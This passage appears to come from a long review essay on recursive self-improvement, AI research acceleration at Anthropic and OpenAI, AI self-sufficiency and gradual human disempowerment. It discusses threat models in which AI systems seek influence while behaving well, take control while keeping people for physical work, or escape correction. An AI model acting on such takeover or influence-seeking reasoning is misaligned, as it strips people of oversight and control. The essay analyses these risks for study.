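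Cotra applies the three stages to both AI research and AI production, making six milestones. Production covers chips, chip factories, the equipment inside them, power stations and everything else that AI runs on. She wouldn't be totally shocked if AI research had already reached adequacy, and expects it to within a couple of years. Parity could take another couple of years. A company would then in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands, so she expects supremacy within one more year, or around 2031 counting from 2026. AI production would follow as the new systems learned physical trades and companies built enough robots for them to operate.

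Adequacy would be almost impossible to observe, because no company would hand its research to AI systems that could only just do it. Supremacy would be easier to notice, but it concerns only output, so people could still be in charge, though their authority could become much harder to keep. A company could have people choose its goals and approve each new model, even though they slowed it down. If removing them would raise its output by 10%, a cautious board might gladly keep them. If removing them would raise output tenfold, keeping them would mean giving up nine-tenths of the company's possible progress, and a competitor that had dismissed its overseers would soon be far ahead.

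### When each improvement speeds up the next

Good's intelligence explosion requires AI to do research and each improvement to make the next one come sooner. New ideas usually get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so an explosion depends on whether AI's ability to find new ideas grows faster than the difficulty of finding them.

Economists and forecasters describe this with a number called *r*. Suppose each doubling of cumulative research effort yields *r* doublings of software efficiency, meaning the amount of useful work that AI can do on the same chips. To double efficiency, cumulative effort then has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). If AI does all the research, doubling its efficiency also doubles the effort it puts in each month. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes

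2^(1/*r*) / 2

times as long as the one before. At *r* = 1 every doubling takes the same time. At *r* = 1.2 each takes about 11 percent less time than the last, and at *r* = 0.8 about 19 percent more.

These small differences add up. If the first doubling takes a year, the tenth takes about four months at *r* = 1.2 but nearly five years at *r* = 0.8. Even at *r* = 1.2, the first ten doublings take more than six years in total, so an *r* only slightly above 1 wouldn't produce a sudden explosion.

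Nobody has measured *r* well. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation, used a central estimate of about 1.2 but treated anything from 0.4 to 3.6 as plausible. At 0.4 each doubling would take almost three times as long as the one before, while at 3.6 it would take 39 percent less time. The historical evidence is thin. One machine learning estimate covers ten years of work on computer vision, and another covers only four years of work on making AI learn from fewer trials. The researchers who reviewed the estimation methods found serious problems with all of them. *r* could also fall over time, since software can't become more efficient forever.

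### Chips and experiments

The calculation assumes that twice as much efficiency means twice as much research. But researchers have to test their ideas on chips, and a million AI researchers with only as many chips as a thousand human researchers use might spend most of their time waiting. If a doubling of efficiency raises the research effort by only 62 percent, then even at *r* = 1.2 each doubling takes about 10 percent longer than the last, so progress slows down instead of accelerating. But more efficient software also lets the same chips run more experiments. How far this helps depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments or have to test their ideas on models as large as the ones they want to build.

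A related argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that says the slow parts of a process limit the gain from speeding up the rest. *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* points out that if AI can't speed up 1 percent of the work in AI research, progress can become at most 100 times faster. This is correct but not very reassuring, since a century of research would then take a year. A bottleneck has to be large to slow progress much. If AI couldn't speed up half the work, for example, progress could become at most twice as fast. The discussion also accepts that better judgement can partly make up for slow experiments, because a researcher who chooses them well needs fewer.

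### Is Anthropic's research getting faster?

The most detailed evidence about a real company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

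The team found that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic had made about two years of ordinary progress in one year. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models doesn't explain this. It tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. On a simple reading, AI assistance alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate. Other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025 than they do now.

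This estimate is higher than earlier ones. In September, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document describing the model's abilities and risks. The card put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* by the blogger thezvi. METR's figure is higher partly because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. Someone who looked only at public models could reasonably have concluded that there had been one jump and no other change.

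There are good reasons for caution. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Most of the tasks also have clear answers, so the models may have improved less at the messier parts of real work. And outsiders can't check the most important evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of it.

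Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is suspicious of all this. He points out that METR has close ties to the industry it monitors, and that the findings appeared just before Anthropic's stock-market listing, for which it sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion. A company selling shares benefits if investors believe its product is improving itself. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, gives a different reason for the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. Both motives could be real. According to thezvi, METR's team hadn't expected to find much acceleration, which counts in its favour.

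Anthropic's staff make much bigger claims. Those who used its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* recounts. That was twice what employees had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. A company whose staff are 12 times as productive but whose models improve only 1.9 times as fast needs some explaining. Amdahl's law offers one. If AI makes 52 percent of the work 12 times faster and leaves the other 48 percent alone, the whole speeds up by

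1 / (0.48 + 0.52/12) ≈ 1.9

If that were right, even an infinitely fast AI would raise the pace to only about 2.1 times the old one until it learned to do some of the remaining 48 percent. A simpler explanation is that the staff are wrong. In an earlier trial, METR randomly allowed or forbade experienced software developers to use AI. The developers believed AI had made them faster, but it had slowed them down. The tools were much weaker then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed now.

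Even a reliable figure of 1.9 wouldn't show that AI improvement has become self-sustaining. AI assistance might double the pace once without raising it further. An explosion requires the pace to keep rising, and one year of data can't distinguish a continuing rise from a single jump. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of ideas, data, training compute or compute for experiments would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, so it isn't confident in this conclusion. thezvi extrapolates to full recursive self-improvement in less than a year, but admits the extrapolation is naive.

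Faster research affects people's influence even if the pace never rises again, because institutions don't speed up with it. If a government takes three years to pass a law and start enforcing it, AI ordinarily advances by three years in that time. At 1.9 times the pace, AI would make what used to be 5.7 years of progress. A point of no return that depends on what AI can do would arrive sooner, leaving people less time to prepare.

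### Who has the ideas?

AI has taken over much more of the work in AI research than of the thinking behind it. Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Forecaster Benjamin Todd extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and come close to automating it fully by the end of that year. But half a year of figures from one company is a weak basis for a forecast, and the last tasks AI takes over will probably be the hardest.

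The situation at OpenAI is similar. In September the company announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, under human direction. At that time people had to intervene in more than half of the successful runs on tasks lasting four to eight hours. When Naam looked at OpenAI's results on real research tasks in September, he saw no upward trend. OpenAI has since reported a rise in success rates, which counts against his view. But the company warns that its researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegate, and people who work with agents every day do learn which tasks not to give them.

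The results also depend heavily on the task. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), the agents complete without help 79 percent of assignments to monitor a training run, but only 35 percent of those to launch one and 25 percent of those to write code for the systems that run finished models. Even so, the average researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at OpenAI's list prices, 62 percent more than in September.

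OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind its models came from. Those who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited every central idea in GPT-6 Astra to people. They said they developed some of the ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another had the main idea himself, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited every idea they named to people. Several complained that agents lack research taste, the ability to judge which questions are worth pursuing. One had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

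An independent test supports the complaint about taste. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, and the researchers may have preferred their own approach. Still, competent engineering and rejected results are what one would expect from a system that can carry out research but not judge it.

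In Cotra's terms, this evidence suggests the sector is approaching parity but not supremacy. OpenAI's researchers would produce much less without their agents, but the agents would work efficiently on bad questions without the researchers to choose better ones. People in the middle of the profession have probably lost the most relevance so far. In one internal survey at OpenAI, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer helped by a model from 2024.

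Forecasts of full automation vary widely:

- Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30 percent, up from about 15 percent before.
- Kwa (2026), in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, gets a median date of late 2032 from deliberately conservative assumptions.
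- A paper by 22 researchers in September 2026 suggested, as a tentative extrapolation, that AI could do research projects lasting months by the middle of 2028.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project forecast something closer to parity, an "automated coder" that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers. Kokotajlo used to think this would require AI that could do, with 80 percent reliability, tasks that take a person three years. Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him enough that he lowered the requirement to one year. So his forecast changed partly because he revised his estimate of how much ability the job needs, which is also unsettled.

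### Systems that change themselves

Most of the work at Anthropic and OpenAI consists of people using AI to build better AI. Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement refers to, and for now the best answer is a company with thousands of employees. A smaller line of research tries to have AI systems improve themselves directly, without the company.

Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026) reviews these experiments as of November 2026. A change counts as self-improvement only if it carries over to the next round. A model that answers a question better because it thinks for longer hasn't improved itself, since the next question goes to the same model. The process is recursive only if the improved system also helps make the next improvement.

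So far, agents can most easily change the software around the model, including its tools, its notes and the rules for using them. One system, AIDE², ran unattended for eight days and found seven improvements. Another, ELITE, raised its score on a programming test from 60 to 85.6 percent without changing the underlying model. But the model limits how much such changes can improve an agent.

Changing the model itself is harder. In one experiment, a medium-sized model edited its own weights, the numbers it had learned in training. Its score on unfamiliar mathematics problems rose by 6.6 percentage points, and it kept improving for eight rounds. Smaller models gained nothing from the method or damaged themselves. Checking was expensive here too, making up about 75 to 94 percent of the cost of self-improvement in one study, because most proposed changes don't help and the system has to find out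 which ones do. An AI that could generate ideas much faster would still need a way to reject most of them.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a September survey of the field, reached a similar conclusion. Existing systems can keep useful changes, and a few can improve the way they produce later ones, but no study has shown improvement that reliably accelerates. This research is much smaller in scale than the companies' own, and Anthropic and OpenAI may know more than they publish. But it suggests that taking people out of the work altogether is considerably harder than making them faster.

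### From quartz mines to chips

Even AI that did all of its own research would depend on people for chips, buildings and power. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposes a later milestone, when AI could survive and keep copying itself even if everyone died. Machines would then no longer need people to reproduce, as Butler's machines of 1863 did.

The requirements are extreme. Just to stay switched on, the AI systems would have to use robots to repair power stations, data centres and the robots themselves. At first they could multiply by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fitted on the same chips. Eventually they would need more chips, and so they would have to

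1. mine very pure quartz,
2. turn it into silicon wafers,
3. etch circuits into the wafers with lithography machines, which are among the most complicated machines people have ever built,
4. put up buildings for the finished chips, and
5. build new power stations to run them.

To keep going for centuries, AI systems would also need new science to replace materials that ran out, deal with their own pollution, and prepare for disasters such as solar storms that can damage power grids.

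Cotra wrote in January 2026 that within five years AI might be able to build and sustain itself without people, and that within ten years this was more likely than not. In her example, if a plague killed everybody in early 2036, AI systems could probably go on living, growing and evolving for centuries.

Her forecast depends on what companies choose to automate as well as on what AI can do. AI might be able to run a power station, but if people still run it, it will stop working when they die. She expects companies to automate quickly, because AI companies and chip makers already use AI wherever they can and face few regulations that would stop them. She expects AI to do any computer-based job better than the best human expert in the early 2030s. In her interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, she suggests that it might then need only another year or two to control enough robots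 to make more of itself. People would build the first of those robots.

### Hands, elbows and night shifts

The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks Cotra is far too optimistic about AI. In their *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, he gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years and a 10 to 20 percent chance of never arriving. His median estimate is 50 years.

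Lee has spent years writing about robots that worked well but spread slowly. Six years earlier, he visited a university where small wheeled robots delivered lunch, and he wrote that they might soon be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere, even though they needed no great invention. He suspects that repairs, human help and thin profit margins held them back. Self-driving taxis handled nearly every situation correctly ten years ago, but the last fraction of a percent took much longer than expected.

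Lee expects humanoid robots to be harder still. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up an object without crushing it, while current robots are better at dancing than at this kind of handling. A human body can work for decades and heal a cut finger. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week isn't worth buying for most jobs. Once somebody builds a robot as good as a person, Lee thinks companies would need another 10 to 20 years to make 100 million or a billion of them cheaply.

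Cotra replies that the robots' brains may be a bigger problem than their bodies. Companies already make perhaps 10,000 humanoid robots a year. If AI learned to operate them well, the question would be how many it needed and how quickly production could grow. Suppose production starts at 10,000 and doubles every year. After ten years, companies will have built

10,000 × (2^10 − 1) ≈ 10 million robots

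which might be enough for Cotra, who imagines an AI civilisation that needs millions of bodies, but is far short of Lee's 100 million. Getting to 100 million would take a little over 13 years. These totals also assume that no robot ever breaks. If each one lasted only a year, about 5 million would be working at the end of the decade. Annual doubling for a decade is a lot to ask of any industry, so the calculation gives Cotra's forecast some support but leaves it little room for delay.

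Knowledge is another obstacle. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left behind the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things that nobody has written down, such as which settings stop a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that AI companies will train systems on this kind of knowledge, because chip factories can't keep up with demand and anyone who could build more of them would make a fortune. Cotra also argues that a sufficiently intelligent system could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and learn by trial and error. Lee accepts that people will try, but he suspects that firms have already automated most of the routine tasks and that the remaining workers are there to deal with breakdowns.

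Lee's strongest point is that companies may not automate the last 1 percent of each job, because it is often cheaper to bolt a specialised robot to the factory floor and hire someone to bring it boxes than to build a robot that can do both. If companies keep making this choice, automation could reach 99 percent nearly everywhere and still leave people essential on site in every mine, forest and crawl space. Cotra thinks general-purpose robots will eventually take over these leftover jobs, as language models took over coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time. She also thinks very intelligent AI might skip conventional robots and develop tiny, partly biological machines that reproduce themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out, but he thinks it could take decades.

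Lee and Cotra agree on what to watch, including how many humanoid robots companies make, what the robots cost, how often they break and how good their hands are. Given robotics' record so far, Lee's caution about the physical work seems better founded than Cotra's figure of ten years. His caution is less convincing if AI starts to do the engineering, because people were doing it during every delay he describes.

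### How many people does AI still need?

AI self-sufficiency would be a poor warning sign even if everyone agreed on when it would happen. Nobody can test for it without removing every human. Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work, people do odd jobs, and no one is sure whether AI could manage without them. She also calls self-sufficiency "a pretty late milestone". AI systems would need to be self-sufficient before killing everyone, or they would destroy themselves too, but they could take control much earlier and keep people alive to do the physical work.

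Lee thinks AI might be able to run a whole society ten years or more before robots could replace the people in it. AI would make all the important decisions, and people wearing cameras and earpieces would do exactly as it told them. He hopes they wouldn't put up with this arrangement.

The number of people AI needs is therefore more informative than whether it needs any. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people currently keep the world's AI running, and she would like someone to count them each year. Millions of people are too many to bribe or threaten, and AI would stop running if they refused to work. If AI needed only a thousand people, she argues, coerced workers or willing helpers would be enough to support a takeover. Lee thinks the number will stay far higher than that because the jobs still done by people are spread all over the world.

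The number of people AI still needs can be misleading, though, because small groups of workers often have great power when nobody else can do their job, as air traffic controllers do when they strike. A thousand engineers who alone understood the world's lithography machines could halt AI production, but a thousand people following instructions through an earpiece could not, because the AI could give the earpieces to somebody else. A useful count would therefore include how long it would take to replace each group, since workers can become easy to replace with other people many years before AI can do without people altogether.

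## Could people lose influence without any single event?

If AI made nearly everyone easy to replace, people would lose the bargaining power that strikers have now, even if no machine attacked them and no government changed a law. This gradual disempowerment would result from many separate decisions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how it could happen.

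### Why institutions look after people

Kulveit and colleagues think economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well mostly because they depend on people. A café sells decent coffee because its customers have money, and most customers have money because somebody needs their work. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60 percent of national output, and consumer spending about 70 percent. People also influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting a company. But the dependence may do more than any of these to keep institutions serving people, and it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy without it.

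Governments need people to work, pay taxes and fight, and that need historically gave rulers a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs guards, who can refuse an order or join a coup. Culture has a similar safeguard, because ideas depend on people to spread them. A belief that ruined every community that adopted it would tend to disappear along with those communities.

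AI could remove this dependence. A person using a calculator still has to know which sums are worth doing, but AI can increasingly work that out too. A firm can copy an AI worker for the price of the computing power, and it pays no minimum wage or social security contributions for the copy. A firm that plans to automate a job already has little reason to train anyone for it, which is how the bank with 200 loan officers lost its ability to lend by hand.

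Anyone who holds back then loses ground to competitors, but how much depends on what holding back costs. Suppose one firm reinvests all its profits while a rival spends some of its profits on keeping people in charge, and each firm's growth rate is proportional to the share of its profits it reinvests. By the time the first firm has grown 100-fold, a rival that spends 4 percent on people has grown 100^0.96, or about 83-fold, and is still a serious competitor. A rival that spends half has grown only tenfold. The argument therefore holds only if human involvement is expensive, as it would be if people were much slower than the machines they supervised.

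The last premise is that losses in one part of society cause losses in others. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to influence laws and public attitudes, and companies that profit from replacing people could do the same. A remedy in one place can also create a weakness elsewhere. For example, if the state supports everyone who has lost their job, they keep an income but become dependent on the state.

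According to this argument, people as a whole could lose control even if AI improved gradually and every system did what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this.

### Rich but unimportant, or unable to afford food?

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may live better than they do now but control less and less of what happens. The researchers compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever while their cultures remain marginal in the countries around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. AI companies might outbid them for land and energy, or suppliers might stop making things that only people want.

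The case for relative disempowerment is stronger. If the economy grew 100-fold and people's share of it fell from 100 to 2 percent, they would still have twice as much as before. But the supply of some necessities, such as farmland, can't grow with the economy, so people with twice the income might still be outbid for a field by a company building a data centre. A government could reserve the field for farming, but people would need some control over the government to get it to do so.

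### From wages to votes

People might lose that control in a hypothetical country that taxes wages at 30 percent and profits at 15 percent. AI then doubles the country's output, but most of the income goes to the owners of machines.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 |
| Wages | 60 | 20 |
| Profits | 40 | 180 |
| Tax on wages | 18 | 6 |
| Tax on profits | 6 | 27 |
| Total tax | 24 | 33 |
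| Share of tax from wages | 75% | 18% |

Wages have fallen by two-thirds, but the government is richer than before and could easily make up workers' losses. Workers used to keep 42 after tax and now keep 14, so they need another 28. The government could pay them that, and still spend 24 on public services, by raising the tax on profits to about 26 percent.

But those workers would then get two-thirds of their income from a political decision that the government could reverse. Before AI, a government that let its workers become sick or badly educated soon ran short of money. In this scenario, it could neglect them and lose little. If they went on strike, they would hardly reduce its revenue, and they would lose more than the government did. The owners of the machines would have much more leverage, because they would pay 82 percent of the taxes even at the old rates and could threaten to move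 abroad.

Kulveit and colleagues support this last step with the example of rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. Such governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics. But Norway, which was already a democracy when it found oil, has remained one. Pensioners are also an exception, since they do little paid work but are among the voters politicians are most afraid to offend.

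Both examples suggest that votes can still matter when the voters' work isn't needed. Neither fully refutes the argument, because Norway still needs workers, and pensioners live in countries where people staff the police, the army and the civil service. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to replace many of those people too. Officials could then no longer block an unlawful order by refusing to carry it out, and AI surveillance could help a government stop a protest before it grew. Voting would be the only remaining protection, and nobody has tested how well it works alone.

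Pay could also be a misleading guide to how far this process had gone. In a simple model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while AI makes workers more productive, then collapse before machines can do every task, so workers could get their best pay rises shortly before losing their bargaining power.

### Good numbers, bad results

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had described a slow loss of control six years earlier in *What failure looks like* (2019), and explained why people might not notice it. Machine learning is best at goals that people can measure quickly, so it is better at reducing reported crime than at preventing crime. A police force can reduce reports by solving cases, but also by discouraging victims from complaining. A system that tries millions of strategies will find the second method if it is easier.

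At first, people could correct such faults by choosing better measures. Eventually the systems would become too complicated for people to correct without AI, which would also pursue something measurable. Investors would own shares in ever more profitable companies, and their advisers would convince them that their money was changing the world. Christiano doubts that people would agree at any single point that things had gone wrong, since many of them really would be getting richer for a while.

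Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, explains why stopping one company might not help. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he imagines software that automates most of a manager's job. Companies that use it make deals faster and increasingly trade with one another, because companies run by people are too slow. They eventually form a "production web" that makes its own materials, machines and software, and needs nothing from outside. The web sells people cheap goods, so courts that judge companies by the benefit to consumers find nothing to punish. People depend on the web too much to shut it down by the time they realise that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival.

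Critch tells the story several ways. Managers lose their jobs before engineers in one version and after them in another. In a third, banks automate instead of being bypassed, and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow faster. The result is the same each time because competition keeps rewarding whoever automates next. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which will get there even if one member wanders off or somebody else takes the lead. Persuading the whole group to change plans would work better than holding back one person.

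*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a self-reinforcing dependence on AI that would make the process harder to reverse even without competition. People leave a decision to AI because it does the job well. They then get less practice, and the systems around them become more complicated, so taking the decision back gets harder each year. This makes it sensible to hand over the next decision as well. A monopoly could become dependent in this way even without the fear of losing business that leads Critch's companies to automate.

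### Are workers becoming dispensable?

*We Won't Be Missed* (2025), by the economist Pascual Restrepo, supports part of the economic premise. He assumes that AI can do all economically valuable work and that computing power keeps expanding. Under these assumptions, the economy eventually automates all the work that is essential for growth, which he calls bottleneck work. People may keep some of the supplementary work, which isn't essential for growth. Their wages approach the cost of the computing power needed to replace them, and labour's share of national income approaches zero.

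In Restrepo's model, wages don't have to fall for workers to become unimportant. If total pay stays at 60 while output rises from 100 to 6,000, labour's share drops from 60 percent to 1 percent. Workers would be no poorer, but output would barely fall if they stopped working. This scenario fits relative disempowerment much better than absolute. It also depends on AI learning to do all the physical work, which Timothy B. Lee expects to take decades.

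Evidence so far shows little of this. The August 2026 update of Stanford's "Canaries" study, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, found no widespread displacement of workers, but employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. If AI is the cause, employers are behaving like the bank, keeping experienced staff while hiring fewer beginners. The harm could go beyond the lost jobs, because those beginners would have become the experienced staff of the 2040s.

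Figures cited the same month by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok show that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. That increase is steady but not rapid, and a firm that uses AI hasn't necessarily replaced anyone. Large firms are moving faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of companies that saw any effect on their earnings was flat at 37 percent. If most adopters don't yet earn more, firms that hold back can't be losing much to them. Competition may intensify as the systems improve, but for now the premise that it forces firms to adopt AI is the least well supported of the premises.

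People will probably have to compete with coworkers who use AI before they have to compete with AI alone. Sharma and colleagues warn that this could shift values even while people keep their jobs. Reporters who produce three times as many articles with AI may drive out those who work without it, even if the AI-assisted articles are further from what their writers think is worth saying. Employment statistics wouldn't show this shift in values, because the reporters who use AI would still be employed.

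### Would owners and voters keep control?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, from August 2025, accepts that people might stop earning wages but asks why AI systems would end up with the money. It points out that people own the machines, so the profits go to people, who can have AI invest them. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition from cheap copies could push those wages down to what the systems cost to run. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50% and give the money to people. People with money would keep some control over culture because, as customers, they would still decide what sells.

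The critic also doubts that the most powerful people would lose control. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the governments that matter most. If their AI systems are honest and loyal, the systems will warn them in time, and a group that small should be able to agree on a remedy. The critic therefore thinks aligned AI would probably lead to extreme concentration of power, and guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

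This is a good objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose influence, but it offers little comfort to most people, since the critic expects only a small fraction of them to own much capital. For a taxi driver who has lost both her job and her political influence, it makes little difference whether an AI system or a dozen shareholders gained what she lost. The difference does matter to the chances of reversing the change, because shareholders can die, quarrel or change their minds.

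Jan Kulveit answered in a comment on the essay that buying shares in the whole market is harder while technology is transforming it, because the most valuable companies may not be in the index yet. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, he and his colleagues cite the English landowners who lost power to industrialists despite starting out rich. Property rights also depend on a state that enforces them, so living on dividends makes people more dependent on the state. Another commenter added that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to buy shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Anthropic has since moved to list its shares, which weakens that example, although people still need savings to buy them.

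Kulveit's other answer is that people could keep their power only on paper. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king no longer decides how much to collect or how to spend it. AI systems in government might likewise serve the institution and leave its officials to sign what the systems produce. If the systems instead served one person, such as a president, the country would be on its way to dictatorship. The critic replied that officials would foresee losing power to systems that served the institution and would change the systems' goals.

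Another reader objected that the English kings' loss of power looks more like a series of takeovers than a gradual decline. Charles I was beheaded, James II was overthrown, and later kings gave up their remaining powers after seeing what had happened to others. The history does support the narrower point that a title can survive for centuries after the power behind it has gone.

The critic also tried to build the best case for gradual disempowerment, and found it more convincing than expected. In that case, people prefer AI that flatters them, so companies sell it. Politicians and executives want AI that justifies what they are already doing, and eventually nobody has an adviser who will tell them the truth. The critic still considers this unlikely, because AI has to be truthful about things people can check, and that honesty might carry over to other subjects. Even so, being technically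 able to make AI honest isn't enough if customers don't want honest AI.

A legal version of the optimists' case relies on democracy. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes the A-corp, a kind of corporation for AI agents that has a human owner. The paper answers the worry about disempowerment by noting that people could still vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. But it also acknowledges that an owner might rationally pay a successful AI system a salary by letting it use some of the company's assets for its own goals. This is one way AI systems could come to control wealth without stealing it.

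*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that the laws and property rights protecting people would still need an enforcer if people no longer had anything that AI needs. The enforcer would be either another AI system, which would have to care about people, or a constraint built into the AI itself, and both are forms of alignment. The optimists can therefore rely on property and voting only if they are confident that AI will stay aligned after people have lost the power to correct it.

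### Riots, strikes and the social singularity

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that people in these scenarios put up with far more than real people would. Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as people organising when they notice they are losing out. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike for rules on AI, and other opponents have held hunger strikes or tried to corrupt AI training data.

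He expects the conflict to grow because AI threatens skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were. People whose income depends on AI could form a bloc of "AI-loyalists", and those who have lost work or freedom could join a movement against it. Personal feelings could widen the split, because some people will become attached to AI companions and others will rebel against systems that tell them what to do.

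Jedlička also doubts the change would happen at the same speed everywhere. The European Union has stronger protection for workers than the United States, while China's government can control both the companies and the public debate. A country with good unemployment insurance might absorb a shock that caused riots elsewhere. Christiano expects any state that seriously slowed AI to fall behind economically and militarily, which is the usual argument against moving slowly. But if several large economies moved slowly together, each would have less to lose.

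Jedlička suggests that people may react to AI before it has the abilities they expect. He uses "social singularity" for a break in society caused by the expectation that AI is about to pass some great threshold. The break has to be strong enough to change how people build, use or govern AI, so an ordinary protest doesn't count. Expectations can have similar power in banking, where a sound bank can fail because enough depositors believe it will and withdraw their money. With AI, though, they might prevent what people expect. The turning point could then be an election or an uprising, at a time when AI was still unable to replace most workers.

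This is a real gap in the gradual scenarios, but Jedlička's examples don't show that resistance would succeed. He accepts that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers, and AI would change that. Writers could stop production in 2023 because studios had no good substitute for them, and the same strike would be much weaker against a studio that had one. Kulveit and colleagues also consider revolt, and argue that AI would make it easier for governments to suppress. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, when people have the most bargaining power, although that is also when they have the least reason to be angry.

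Jedlička doesn't claim to know how such a conflict would end. A failed uprising could strengthen the existing order for decades. He also concedes that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a revolt broke out with little warning.

### Slow causes and sudden losses

Several accounts of gradual decline also include a sudden break. In the second half of Christiano's essay, some AI systems learn to seek influence and behave well as long as that serves them. Eventually society depends on automation so heavily that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. A war or cyberattack then sets off such a failure, or generals find that their orders have no effect. Atoosa Kasirzadeh also expects small harms to weaken society until one event causes a collapse. Kulveit and colleagues list the tipping points of human influence among the open research questions.

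A toy model shows how steady pressure can produce a tipping point. Let *I* be people's influence, from 0 to 1, and let *p* be the amount that replacement by AI removes each year. People also win some influence back, as Jedlička expects. They need a reason to fight, so they win back more when they have lost more, but they also need enough remaining influence to fight with. The yearly change in influence could then be

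0.4 × *I* × (1 − *I*) − *p*

People can win back influence fastest when it is at 0.5, at a rate of 0.1 a year. If *p* is 0.064, influence settles at 0.8. If *p* rises to 0.096, influence settles at 0.6, which is a serious loss. At a slightly higher *p* of 0.104, influence never settles and eventually falls to nothing. It takes about 39 years to fall from 0.6 to 0.4, then about 15 years to fall from 0.4 to nothing.

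The turning point in this model is the day *p* passes 0.1, and nobody would notice anything unusual that day. The point of no return comes decades later. If people eventually bring *p* back down to 0.096, their influence will recover to 0.6 as long as it is still above 0.4. Once it has fallen below 0.4, it will keep falling, because they no longer have enough influence to win back what they lose each year.

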